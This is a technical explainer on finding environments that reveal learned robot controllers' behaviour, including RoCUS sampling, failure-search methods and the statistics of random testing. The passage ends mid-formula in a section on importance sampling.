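# Finding environments that reveal what a robot controller has learned, and using them to debug its reward function

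## What a robot controller learns and what ordinary tests show of it

A robot controller is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers write some controllers by hand and train others as neural networks, often using reinforcement learning, where the controller is called a policy. The robot tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and a formula called the reward function scores what happens. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Because the designer writes the reward function and not the behaviour itself, they have to run the network to learn what it does, and they see only what it does in the situations chosen for the run.

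### An arm rewarded for getting close

In *RoCUS*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020) trained a controller simple enough to show how much this leaves unknown. Their simulated arm has seven joints and stands beside a table with a T-shaped divider. Its hand has to reach a target under the divider, on the left or right. An environment is one test situation, here one target position. A rollout is one run of the controller in an environment, and the trajectory is the path the arm takes. The environment distribution gives the probability that the robot will face each environment in use, or the designer's assumption about that probability. Here the target is equally likely to be anywhere in two boxes, one on each side.

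At every step the network takes in 22 numbers (the joint angles, the hand's position, orientation and velocity, the target's position, and the offset between hand and target) and returns seven, a small movement for each joint. The reward at each step depends only on d, the distance to the target. The simplest such reward is −d, and training raises the sum of −d over the trajectory, averaged over the environment distribution, so an environment that comes up once in a thousand draws has a thousandth of the weight. During training the network adds random variation to its movements to find better ones. Zhou and colleagues switched this variation off at test time, so the same target always gives the same trajectory. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is still the usual choice. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands, of which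 60 describe learning from a reward, and 49 of those 60 name PPO.

The reward depends only on how close the hand is to the target at each step. A target position has three coordinates and the arm has seven joints, so the elbow can move quite freely while the hand follows the same path. A rollout in which the elbow swings smoothly therefore earns exactly the same reward as one in which it shudders, if the hand is equally close to the target at every step. A collision with the divider that stalls the arm lowers the reward, because the hand stays far from the target for longer. But passing one centimetre from the divider's edge is penalised no more than passing ten centimetres from it, and may even earn more reward because the short way round an edge runs close to it.

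Zhou and colleagues call a behaviour intentional if the objective explicitly rewards it, and emergent if the controller shows it even though the objective leaves it out. For this arm, the final distance to the target is intentional, while smoothness and clearance are emergent. Zhou and colleagues attribute emergent behaviours to the arm's mechanical structure, chance in training and the built-in tendencies of the network. The same controller may move smoothly to some targets and jerkily to others. Searching for such differences requires a behaviour function, which measures a behaviour as a number. Examples are average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and average distance to the nearest obstacle along the trajectory.

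Emergent behaviour can still depend partly on the reward. Zhou and colleagues also looked for motions that would mislead an onlooker, in which the hand first swings to the wrong side of the divider. They found none from the learned controller in 2,000 targets and considered this mostly unsurprising, since swinging the wrong way adds distance.

Designers can put smoothness and clearance into the reward, but even when they add terms, they leave most things out. Abuelsamen reviewed 21 methods for turning an object within a robot hand, whose rewards had between one and ten terms. About half penalised effort. Only three included any measure of the contact between hand and object, and none penalised the hand for overlapping with the object, which simulators allow to some degree. Extra terms can also stop a controller from learning its task. RotateIt, a controller for rotating objects in the hand,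 learned only to hold the object still when one penalty applied from the start, so its developers had to phase that penalty in gradually.

The reward function a designer writes is a proxy reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) distinguish it from the true reward, which would lead to the wanted behaviour in every environment. They describe reward design as trial and error, in which the designer tests the proxy in some environments, finds one where it rewards the wrong thing, and revises it. How soon the designer finds such an environment depends on the tests.

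### Fixed tests and random tests

A fixed test uses environments that people choose in advance and reuse for each version of the controller, which makes it good for comparison. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, had a pair of real arms fold a T-shirt from five starting arrangements, five times each, under two controllers that had learned by imitating human demonstrations. The controllers succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so a tester who had given one controller the easy arrangements and the other the hard ones would have reported a large but spurious difference. After the laboratory was reorganised, the first controller failed in all 8 runs from four of the same arrangements, where it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20. It had never failed before from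 two of those four. Because the starting arrangements had not changed, something else in the room probably caused the drop.

A fixed test covers only what its designers thought of. *ROBOGATE* (2026) criticizes the standard benchmark suites for this limitation. RLBench, for example, offers 100 manipulation tasks but only under nominal conditions. A pass-or-fail result also hides most emergent behaviour, whatever the environments. Kress-Gazit and colleagues measured the smoothness of a controller that pushes a bowl across a table, on a scale where more negative means less smooth. Its rollouts ranged from −2.72 to −11.13, and the rollouts at both extremes counted as successes.

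A random test estimates how often a controller fails by running it in environments drawn from the environment distribution. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives the standard formulation, in which each rollout gets a score between 0 and 1 and the tester reports an interval that, with high probability, contains the mean score over the distribution. The failure rate, the share of rollouts that fail a stated criterion, is the mean score when each rollout scores 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise.

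Confidence intervals on success rates are wide at the numbers of trials that roboticists can practically run. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the 95% interval at about ±30 percentage points for 10 trials when the success rate is near one half, and at about ±10 points for 100. Even ten successes in ten trials leave a range from 72% to 100%, according to the intervals tabulated in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). For twenty out of twenty, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2% and warns that such bounds do not establish robustness once the distribution shifts. Only 70 of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey state how many trials a success rate is based on, and where they give a count per task or condition, the most common is 10. With 20 trials each, two controllers whose success rates differ by 20 points are statistically indistinguishable. Matching the starting conditions, as a fixed test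 does, brings the number of trials needed to detect such a gap down to 57 pairs by Abuelsamen's calculation, which assumes that the two controllers disagree on 30% of the pairs.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

These numbers concern success rates in the middle of the range. Suppose instead that the arm grazes the divider in 1 of every 1,000 environments. The chance of seeing this at least once in 100 independent random rollouts is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. A 95% chance requires 0.999^n ≤ 0.05, where n is the number of rollouts, so n ≈ 3,000. In general, a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a small probability p requires about 3/p rollouts.

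Testers can also run this calculation backwards to bound the rate of an unseen behaviour. If a behaviour never appears in n random rollouts, its rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. At higher rates, the chance of never seeing it in n rollouts would be less than 5%.

| Random rollouts | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | Highest plausible rate if it never appears |
|---|---|---|
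| 10 | 1.0% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 0.1% |

So if the 2,000 targets were independent random draws, the absence of misleading motions among them is still consistent with a rate of about 0.15%. Estimating how often a behaviour occurs also takes many more rollouts than seeing it once. A 1-in-1,000 behaviour is expected to appear three times in 3,000 rollouts, which is enough to conclude little more than that the rate is low. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about 100 sightings, or about 100,000 rollouts for this behaviour.

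Whether this matters depends on how long a rollout takes. On a real robot hand, at the one minute per rollout that Abuelsamen uses for budgeting, 3,000 rollouts take 50 hours, not counting repairs. Simulation is much faster. Zhou and colleagues drew 10,000 samples in one to three hours on a consumer-grade computer, so 3,000 random rollouts of their arm should take under an hour, and plain random testing can easily find a behaviour with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. Much rarer failures take far longer to find. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) includes a simulated lander that fails with an estimated probability of 5.6 in 10 million, a figure that took two billion random samples and 520 days of sampling time. Most of those samples were needed only to make the estimate precise, since two billion samples contain about 1,100 failures. A 95%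 chance of seeing at least one failure would take about 5.4 million samples, or about 33 hours at the same speed. The case for more sophisticated methods than random testing is therefore strongest where rollouts are slow or the behaviour is very rare, and weak for a common fault in a quick simulation.

### Searched tests

In a searched test, an algorithm chooses environments using the results of the controller's earlier rollouts, guided by a number that scores each rollout. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this number a cost function in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They give miss distance, the closest that two moving bodies come to each other, as a common choice. If one target brings the elbow within four centimetres of the divider and a neighbouring target brings it within three, the algorithm tries targets further along in that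 direction. A random test draws its next target without using either result.

*DreamTest* (2026) describes a current method of searching for environments in which a controller trained by reinforcement learning will fail. Each environment is represented as a list of numbers. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates promising lists, or a hill climber makes small changes to a list and keeps those that raise its score. The score comes from a surrogate model trained to predict whether the controller will fail, so the simulator doesn't have to run for every candidate.

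Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that people tend to lump together as testing: finding any environment in which the system violates a stated requirement, finding the most probable such environment, and estimating the probability of a violation, which is an average over the environment distribution. Search is suited to finding failures. A single failure proves that the controller can fail, and testers can rerun and vary the environment that produced it to see which conditions matter. A search that finds no failure proves much less, because it may have started in the wrong region or followed a misleading cost function.

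A search for failures does not measure how often a controller fails. Suppose the arm grazes the divider in 0.1% of environments, and a search finds 400 grazes in 1,000 rollouts. The resulting 40% measures how well the search concentrated on failures, and a better search on the same controller would raise it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) lists this share as a measure of search performance, notes that it is "sometimes called the failure rate", and treats the probability of failure as a separate quantity. The raw count can mislead as well. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that searches for failures tend to converge on a single one, so the 400 grazes could be one fault seen 400 times. *DreamTest* adds that a search which starts from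 known failures may replay them, and counts only novel ones.

Importance sampling can recover a failure rate from a skewed sample, and *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023) recommends it for rare events. The tester deliberately draws more of the dangerous environments, then weights each result by p/q, where p is the environment's probability in use and q is its probability under the skewed draw. In the example, the sampler visits the failing environments 400 times as often as they occur in use, so each failure counts for 1/400 and the 40% becomes 0.1%. The method requires knowing q, which an ordinary hill climber or genetic algorithm does not provide, so the tester cannot convert its share of failures to a rate.

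A simpler method is to run N random environments, compute the behaviour function for each rollout, and look at the k most extreme. This needs no cost function beyond the behaviour function, and the same N rollouts give an unbiased estimate of how often the behaviour occurs. If N is too small, the striking cases never come up. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with their own sampler and found that when N is very large, the k selected rollouts cluster around the single most extreme kind of environment and the other kinds drop out. The method is also wasteful for collecting many examples, since getting ten rollouts from the most extreme thousandth takes about 10,000 runs. Even so, a search algorithm has to beat this method on an equal budget of rollouts, which is much harder than beating a person who glances at a few random rollouts.

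Three questions determine how useful search is to a designer. Does it find behaviour that random tests using the same amount of computation miss? Does seeing what it finds help people understand the controller well enough to predict what it will do in an environment they have not seen? Do designers who use its findings write reward functions that make the robot behave better in new environments? Simulation is enough to answer the first question, but the other two require testing with people. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. A search may find hundreds of real failures without helping people understand the controller, and a designer may understand a fault without knowing which term of the reward to change.

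## Case studies that sample likely environments showing a chosen behaviour

RoCUS (Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling), a method by Zhou and colleagues, looks for environments that are likely to occur when the robot is in use and that also show a behaviour the designer has chosen. Likelihood matters because the most extreme example of a behaviour is often an unlikely one. Zhou and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves badly when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour, which is of little use to a designer whose car will drive only in New York City. That designer would learn more from a milder swerve when a pedestrian steps towards the car.

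RoCUS grew out of a method for image classifiers. A classifier takes in an image x and returns f(x), its confidence in each possible label. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) sampled images that are likely under a chosen distribution p(x) and that give the classifier a chosen confidence, such as 50% in each of two labels. Almost no image gives exactly 50% and 50%, so the method accepted near misses, giving less weight to those further from the target along a bell curve whose width, σ, was set by hand to 0.05. In one computer-drawn scene of cubes and cylinders, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was a sphere. Removing one small red cylinder lowered this to 0.1%. Among 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, only 12 split the classifier's confidence roughly evenly between two digits, and these covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs. Bayes-TrEx found examples for 38 pairs,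 but it drew them from a generative model that produces blurry digits. With a sharper model it rarely found any.

### Behaviour functions

To use RoCUS, a designer supplies a simulator, an environment distribution p(e) and a behaviour function b. Most of the behaviour functions that Zhou and colleagues define are averages along the trajectory:

b = (1/L) ∫ V(x) ds

Here x is the robot's position, V(x) is the quantity of interest at that position, ds is a short piece of the path, and L is the path's length. Dividing by L keeps a path from scoring higher just because it is long. In the table, d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest obstacle.

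| Behaviour | Formula |
|---|---|
| Trajectory length | L = ∫ ds |
| Average speed, acceleration or jerk | (1/L) ∫ V(x) ds, where V is the size of the first, second or third time derivative of x |
| Deviation from a straight line | (1/L) ∫ V(x) ds, where V is the distance from x to the line between the start and end points |
| Obstacle clearance | (1/L) ∫ d(x) ds |
| Speed near obstacles | ∫ (speed / d(x)) ds divided by ∫ (1 / d(x)) ds |
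| Legibility | (1/L) ∫ V(x) ds, where V is the probability that an onlooker at x would assign to the robot's true goal |

Because obstacle clearance is an average, a trajectory that stays 20 cm from every obstacle for most of its length but briefly passes 1 cm from an edge still scores close to 20 cm. A designer who worries about such close passes needs the minimum distance instead, and can supply it as a custom behaviour function.

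### Matching mode and maximal mode

In matching mode, the designer names a target value b*, for example a commute that takes an hour. The ideal sampler would return only environments in which b equals b*, each as often as p(e) dictates. When b is continuous, virtually no environment meets the target exactly, and a sampler that gives no credit for near misses has nothing to steer by. RoCUS therefore gives partial credit, as Bayes-TrEx does, and draws environments in proportion to this weight:

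w(e) = p(e) × exp(−(b(e) − b*)² / 2σ²)

In Bayesian terms, p(e) is the prior, the exponential is the likelihood, and the samples come from the posterior. This version of the formula assumes the controller always produces the same trajectory in the same environment, so b depends only on e.

The width σ determines how close b must be to the target b* to earn credit. RoCUS calculates it from α, a share between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. It first runs random rollouts to estimate how b is distributed, then picks the σ for which a share α of all rollouts would fall between b* − √3σ and b* + √3σ. The factor √3 comes from approximating the bell curve by a flat band with the same standard deviation, which extends √3σ on either side of its centre. If the credit were a flat band, the method would amount to running random environments and keeping the share α whose behaviour is closest to the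 target. Because α is a share, its meaning does not depend on the units of b.

Matching mode has no suitable target for a designer who wants the largest swerves, since the target would be infinite. Maximal mode solves this by converting b to a number β between 0 and 1:

b₀ = (b − mean of b) / (standard deviation of b)

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−b₀))

w(e) = p(e) × exp(−(1 − β)² / 2σ²)

The mean and standard deviation are those of b over random environments. RoCUS chooses σ so that a share α of random rollouts has β above 1 − √3σ. Since β levels off near 1, an enormous swerve scores only slightly higher than a large one. To look for the smallest values, the designer negates b.

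### A worked example with a swerving car

Suppose a car meets only four kinds of environment, with the invented probabilities and swerves below. The mean swerve is 0.116 m and the standard deviation is 0.184 m. With σ = 0.1, the weights are as follows.

| Environment | Probability | Swerve | β | Credit | Weight | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.879 | 0.05 m | 0.41 | 0.00000003 | below 0.0000001 | about 0% |
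| Pedestrian | 0.100 | 0.6 m | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.0799 | 87% |
| Branch | 0.020 | 0.5 m | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.0109 | 12% |
| Farm animal | 0.001 | 2 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0010 | 1% |

The sampler returns mostly pedestrians, because a pedestrian receives 80% as much credit as the farm animal and appears 100 times as often. The designer also sees the branch and, in about one sample in a hundred, the animal. An algorithm that only maximised the swerve would return the animal every time.

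A smaller σ brings the result closer to pure maximisation. At σ = 0.02, the farm animal makes up 73% of the samples and the branch almost disappears. At σ = 0.1, α is 0.121, the combined probability of the three environments that make the car swerve noticeably. But in this example every σ from 0.07 to 0.33 gives the same α, and at 0.33 the clear road makes up 60% of the samples. α doesn't determine σ here because the swerve takes only four values, so designers should be careful with α if their behaviour function has only a few possible values. When b varies continuously, α does determine σ.

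### The Metropolis-Hastings loop

In a realistic simulator, nobody can list every environment and work out its weight. RoCUS uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw samples when only the ratios between weights are known:

1. Start from a random environment, run the controller in it and compute its weight.
2. Propose a new environment by making a random change to the current one.
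3. Run the controller in the proposed environment and compute its weight.
4. Divide the new weight by the old one, with a correction if the proposal rule makes the change more readily in one direction than in the other. If the result is at least 1, move to the new environment. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the result.
5. Record the current environment, whether or not it has changed, and return to step 2.

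In the car example, if every proposal is as likely as its reverse, a chain at the pedestrian accepts a move to the farm animal with probability 0.0010/0.0799, or 1.3%. It always accepts the opposite move. In the long run, the chain spends time in each environment in proportion to its weight. Zhou and colleagues discarded the first 5,000 of the 10,000 samples in each run so that the random starting point would not affect the result.

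The size of the changes in step 2 must be chosen carefully. The simulated arm's targets lie in two boxes with a 10 cm gap between them, and sideways changes to the target have a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the chain can jump from one box to the other. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, it would almost never cross, and the samples would show a left-right difference caused by the sampler rather than the controller. Restarting the chain from several random environments helps catch this error.

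Some controllers make random choices, so they can produce different trajectories in the same environment. RoCUS treats the random numbers behind those choices as an extra part of the environment. Step 2 changes them along with the obstacles or the target, and the algorithm accepts or rejects both changes together.

### The controllers and the measured effect

Zhou and colleagues (fifth Conference on Robot Learning) tried RoCUS in two simulated domains. In the navigation domain, a point-sized robot crosses a square arena from the lower left corner to the upper right. Each environment is defined by the 30 coordinates of 15 obstacle points, which merge into irregular obstacles where they lie close together. The second domain is the seven-jointed arm that reaches for a target under the divider on its table.

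The study tested three controllers in each domain. A planner, the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), grows a branching set of collision-free moves until one branch reaches the target. A dynamical system heads straight for the target, using a formula that bends its velocity around obstacles. Both are hand-designed, so only the third controller in each domain, a neural network, is learned. In the navigation domain, it is an imitation learner trained to copy smoothed paths from the planner. It takes in the robot's position and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 16 directions, picks a heading, and gets stuck in about 10% of runs. On the arm, it is the reinforcement-learning controller rewarded for closeness to the target.

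The next table gives the average of each behaviour in random environments, followed by its average in the environments that RoCUS sampled.

| Domain and request | Dynamical system | Learned controller | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: least jerk (× 10⁻⁴) | 18.4 → 14.6 | 6.95 → 3.19 | 4.24 → 2.79 |
| Navigation: least deviation from a straight line | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
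| Navigation: least legibility | 0.819 → 0.650 | 0.877 → 0.784 | 0.798 → 0.669 |
| Navigation: least clearance | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
| Navigation: most clearance | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |
| Arm: least deviation from a straight line | 0.980 → 0.913 | 0.858 → 0.762 | 1.223 → 0.897 |
| Arm: least distance travelled by the hand | 0.934 → 0.623 | 0.958 → 0.691 | 3.741 → 1.192 |

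All 21 averages moved in the requested direction, some by two thirds and others by less than a tenth. This confirms that the sampler works as intended, but not that it beats random testing, since picking the most extreme of many random rollouts would also move the averages. Several of the requests are also for good behaviour. For example, the table covers the environments with the least jerk, whereas a designer looking for faults would want those with the most. For the dynamical system on the arm, a short distance travelled may just mean that the arm got stuck, which happened often.

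### What the samples showed about each controller

The most informative behaviour requested in the navigation domain was minimal deviation from a straight line. For the planner, the sampled obstacles leave a diagonal corridor open between start and target, as expected. For the dynamical system, the obstacles also tend to sit at the two ends of the corridor. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a known quirk of the system's formula, which keeps bending the robot's path around an obstacle after the robot has passed it.

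The imitation learner mostly passed the obstacles on the left, while the other two controllers passed on each side about equally often. Independent restarts of the sampler gave the same result. Because the network's structure does not favour a side, Zhou and colleagues conclude by elimination that chance in generating the training data or in training caused the bias. Training several networks with different random seeds would test this explanation, since some should favour the right if it is correct. They give no count of left and right passes in random environments, so it is unclear whether a designer could have noticed the bias without the sampler.

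The sampled obstacles lay very close to the imitation learner's path. Zhou and colleagues again blame the training data, because smoothing pulls the planner's paths tight around obstacles and the network learned to imitate this. Random testing reveals the fault without any search, since the imitation learner's average clearance in random environments is 0.262, against 0.309 for the dynamical system and 0.312 for the planner.

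For the robot arm, sampling environments that gave the shortest hand movement revealed a left-right asymmetry in the planner. From the starting position, the planner can move the joints directly to some targets on the left, but every target on the right needs at least one intermediate position. This is because the arm's mechanical structure causes the divider to block more of the joint positions needed on the right. The learned controller showed no such asymmetry and had found efficient movements to both sides.

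### The controller that was repaired

The asymmetry led to the study's only repair. When Zhou and colleagues simulated the hand alone, the dynamical system steered it around the divider correctly and succeeded every time. With the whole arm attached, it succeeded in fewer than 15% of runs. They used RoCUS to find successful targets, those where the hand ended up closest to its goal, and all of them were on the left. They concluded that the forearm or elbow was catching on the divider on the right, where the arm's structure makes this more likely. They then doubled the margin that the controller keeps from the divider's edges, from 10 to 20 cm. In a new set of samples, successes appeared on both sides. They write that the success rate improved drastically, but give no figure.

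The repaired controller was hand-designed, and the repair changed its obstacle clearance. Zhou and colleagues did not revise a reward function or run a user study, so RoCUS offers no direct evidence that sampled environments help people understand a controller or write a better reward. For future work, they suggest a use closer to reward design, in which a behaviour function takes the trajectories of two controllers in the same environment and returns the difference, such as how much more a new version swerves than the old one. After each change to a reward, a designer could then look for environments in which the new controller does worse.

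The repair came from looking at where the controller succeeded, and probably did not depend on the sampler either. At a success rate of 10%, 100 random runs contain about ten successes. A designer who plotted the targets of those successes would have seen the same pattern. If success were equally likely on both sides, all ten would fall on the left only once in 1,024 such tests.

### Keeping the k most extreme rollouts

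Zhou and colleagues compared RoCUS with keeping the k most extreme of N random rollouts. They used the dynamical system in the navigation domain and looked for environments where it deviated least from a straight line. With a small N, the selected environments did not reveal the open corridor. With a large N, the corridor was completely open, but the obstacles at its two ends had disappeared. They add that a fixed cut-off treats all rollouts above it as equally important and ignores those just below it, whereas RoCUS gives gradually more weight to stronger examples.

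The comparison consists of plots for one behaviour of one hand-designed controller, and it doesn't measure variety at an equal number of rollouts. Random rollouts also don't require a hard cut-off, because a designer can weight each one by the credit RoCUS would give it. In the car example, 1,000 random drives include on average 100 pedestrians, 20 branches and one farm animal. Weighting these by their credits of 0.80, 0.55 and 1.00 gives shares of 87%, 12% and 1%, the same as the sampler's.

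The sampler can improve on weighted random rollouts only in speed, and α limits the improvement. Of N random rollouts, about αN show the behaviour strongly enough to matter. With a perfect sampler, all N would, a gain of 1/α, or about eightfold in the car example. The real gain is smaller because RoCUS discarded half of its samples and neighbouring samples in a chain resemble each other.

For a behaviour that appears in 1 of every 1,000 environments, the possible gain rises to a factor of 1,000. But calculating σ from such a small α takes several thousand random rollouts, which will already contain a few examples of the behaviour. The designer can avoid these rollouts by setting σ by hand, as in Bayes-TrEx, but then loses the convenient meaning of α.

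More recent work keeps the Bayesian approach but replaces the Markov chain (the step-by-step sampler) with a trained network. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to produce failures in about the proportions in which they occur, so it belongs with the methods that search only for failures. *RoboLab* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, large networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. It varies camera and object positions at random and trains a network to estimate their distribution among successful rollouts. The formula has the same Bayesian form as in RoCUS, which *RoboLab* does not cite.

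In nearly all of the successful rollouts, the wrist camera was close to its normal position, while the external camera could move further. The strongest model, π0.5, succeeded in 85% of runs when the external camera moved and in 60% when the wrist camera did. Success was most likely when objects were about half a metre from the robot's base. *RoboLab* uses success as its outcome, whereas RoCUS can use any graded behaviour. Unlike RoCUS, it does not use earlier rollouts to choose the next environment. It is a random test with a more informative summary, which is reasonable when success and failure are both common.

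### Dependence on the assumed environment distribution

In RoCUS, the probability of an environment comes from a distribution that the designer supplies. Suppose the car from the example moves to a country road, where the probabilities of meeting a pedestrian and a farm animal are swapped, and σ stays at 0.1. The farm animal's share of the samples then rises from 1% to more than 99.9%, even though the car responds to each obstacle exactly as before. Animals are now 100 times as common, and the car's large swerves around them also raise the mean and the standard deviation, which lowers the pedestrian's β from 0.93 to 0.64. A designer who supplied the wrong distribution would therefore misjudge what makes the car swerve.

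RoCUS never returns an environment that has zero probability under the distribution. In the navigation domain, all obstacle points lie in a central square that excludes the robot's starting corner, so sampling cannot show what the robot does when an obstacle blocks it at the start.

Zhou and colleagues use a uniform environment distribution in both domains, so p(e) is the same for every allowed environment and the weights depend on behaviour alone. Their experiments therefore don't test the balance between likelihood and behaviour that motivates the method. They also don't test what Zhou and colleagues present as an advantage of the explicit distribution, which is that a designer can replace it with one that describes a new place of use and look for behaviour that the training environments did not provoke. A stronger test would use a distribution measured where a robot works, with some environments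 much more common than others.

### Dependence on knowing which behaviour to ask for

The designer also has to choose the behaviour function. RoCUS has no setting that searches for surprising behaviour in general, so a designer who doesn't think of jerk won't ask for jerky trajectories. Booth and colleagues warn that users may trust a model too much when the sampler returns nothing bad, and the warning applies equally when the designer has asked for the wrong behaviour.

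A case study can also reveal behaviour that nobody chose to measure. Zhou and colleagues were studying deviation from a straight line when they found that the imitation learner favours the left, which none of their behaviour functions measures. They noticed this because they plotted the trajectories and obstacles instead of reading a single number. Such discoveries require a visible pattern. A plot of paths in a flat arena clearly shows a leftward bias, but a plot of a robot hand's path would not show that it squeezes an object too hard.

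*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) instead uses an algorithm to find the conditions under which a navigation controller does badly, then generates environments that target those weaknesses. For one trained controller, the greatest weakness was the visibility of the target, with a gap of 28.5 percentage points in success rate. Further training in environments that targeted its weaknesses raised its success rate from 82.1% to 85.6%, while training in random environments or ones chosen for difficulty barely helped. The algorithm repeats the diagnosis after each round of training because the main weakness can change.

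*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* spares the designer from guessing which conditions matter, but it still measures poor performance by success rate, so a controller that shudders but reaches every target would show no weakness. It also uses the new environments for more training and doesn't change the reward function. Archives of varied environments instead collect examples across a range of characteristics, although a designer still has to choose the characteristics.

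### Synthesised states

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) generate the picture a controller sees, without running a simulator during the search. They applied the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning for Atari video games and for a simulated car. They first recorded 10,000 frames while the controller was running and trained a generative model to compress each frame to 100 numbers and rebuild it. The training gave extra weight to the parts of the picture that most affect the controller's output, such as the ball in Pong, and penalised the model if the controller responded differently to the rebuilt frame than to the original.

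The designer then chooses a target function T, which serves as the behaviour function. Some of these controllers estimate the future reward of each action. For them, one target function is used to find states where even the best action has a low estimate, and another to find states where one action has a very high estimate and another a very low one. An optimiser adjusts the 100 numbers to minimise T plus a penalty for moving away from the region where the training frames lie, and the model turns the result into a picture.

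In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine has to surface for air, Rupprecht and colleagues generated pictures of states in which the controller strongly favoured a particular action. For every action, some of the pictures showed very little oxygen, although surfacing is the only sensible response to that. They suspected that the controller had not learned to surface, ran it, and found that it died mainly from suffocation. They argue, correctly, that a handful of generated pictures is easier to review than 10,000 frames, but it is even easier to note the cause of death in a few random games.

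The driving experiment shows more clearly what the method might add. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a car's controller in an environment where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe, then generated 16 states in which the controller predicted a low future reward. These states included other cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers inferred that the controller had not learned that hitting people is bad, built a second environment with distracted pedestrians, and saw the car run people over. RoCUS could not have found these collisions with the original environment distribution, because no pedestrian in it steps in front of the car.

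However, the pictures are weak evidence about the controller. The generative model learned from frames in which pedestrians kept out of the way, so it may have been unable to generate images of an imminent collision, whatever the controller had learned. The evidence for the fault comes from the rollouts with distracted pedestrians, an environment that people had to think of and build.

A synthesised state may also be impossible to reach, because it is only a picture, or a short stack of pictures, with no starting position or sequence of actions that leads to it. If the game can never produce the picture, the designer cannot learn from the controller's response how it will behave in use. To show that their states are new, Rupprecht and colleagues report that 73% of the samples differ from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. They do not test whether the states can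 occur, and this omission matters more for pictures that are further from every recorded frame.

A test of how faithfully the model redraws real frames had controllers play from the redrawn pictures. The average score stayed at 14 in Pong but fell from 64 to 31 in Q*bert, so even pictures based on real frames can mislead a controller. RoCUS avoids this problem because it runs each sampled environment in the simulator from the beginning, so the controller reaches every state in the trajectory there.

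Later work has mostly taken other approaches. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the most common way to explain a controller's individual actions is to highlight the parts of the input that influenced them. It counted only five methods that generate alternative states. One of these takes a state from an Atari game and generates a similar one in which the controller acts differently, such as moving left instead of right in Ms. Pac-Man. Staying close to a real state makes impossible images less likely but does not rule them out, since moving a ghost a few pixels can put it inside a wall.

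## Simulation experiments that search for failures

RoCUS can search for any behaviour that a designer can express as a formula. Most research on searched tests has the narrower aim of finding environments where a controller fails a stated criterion, for instance by hitting a wall or falling over. A pass-or-fail outcome makes methods easy to compare, but it gives a search little information about where to look next. If a controller fails once in 100,000 rollouts, the other 99,999 are all recorded as passes, with no indication of which came closest to failing.

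### Learning from the failures of weaker controllers

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues got around this problem by using failures from training. A controller fails much more often while it is still learning, and the training log records the environments in which it fails. They trained a neural network on this log to estimate f(x), the probability that the controller fails in environment x. The network's inputs also included how far training had progressed at each rollout, so it could estimate f(x) for the finished controller. The method assumes that the finished controller fails in the same environments as earlier versions, but less often.

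The search draws n random environments, runs the controller only in the one with the highest f(x), and repeats this until the controller fails. Computing f(x) takes very little computation compared with a rollout, so n can be large. It was 1,000 in the driving experiment and 10,000 in the humanoid one.

Both experiments used controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In the first, the controller drove a simulated car around tracks of varying shape and failed if it hit a wall. In the second, it had to keep a simulated humanoid standing from varying starting poses. The table gives the median number of rollouts before the first failure, over five controllers of each type.

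| Experiment | Search with the predictor | Random tests | Replay of training failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 | 1,000 | no failure found |
| Humanoid | 33 | 110,000 | 10,000 |

Finding one humanoid failure took 77 hours with random tests and 6 minutes with the predictor, or 76 minutes including the time to train the predictor. The number of candidates, n, made little difference by comparison. With a tenth as many, the median numbers of rollouts rose to 23 and 173.

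Replaying old failures was a poor way to test the finished cars. They handled every track where they had crashed during training but still crashed on new ones. A designer who rechecked only those old tracks would have concluded that the cars were safe.

### Turning a biased sample back into a failure rate

Uesato and colleagues also estimated failure rates, using importance sampling with a bias towards dangerous environments that they created themselves. They drew a random environment x, ran it with probability √f(x), and otherwise discarded it. After T rollouts, the estimated failure rate is

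P = (1/T) × Σ C × Z / √f(x)

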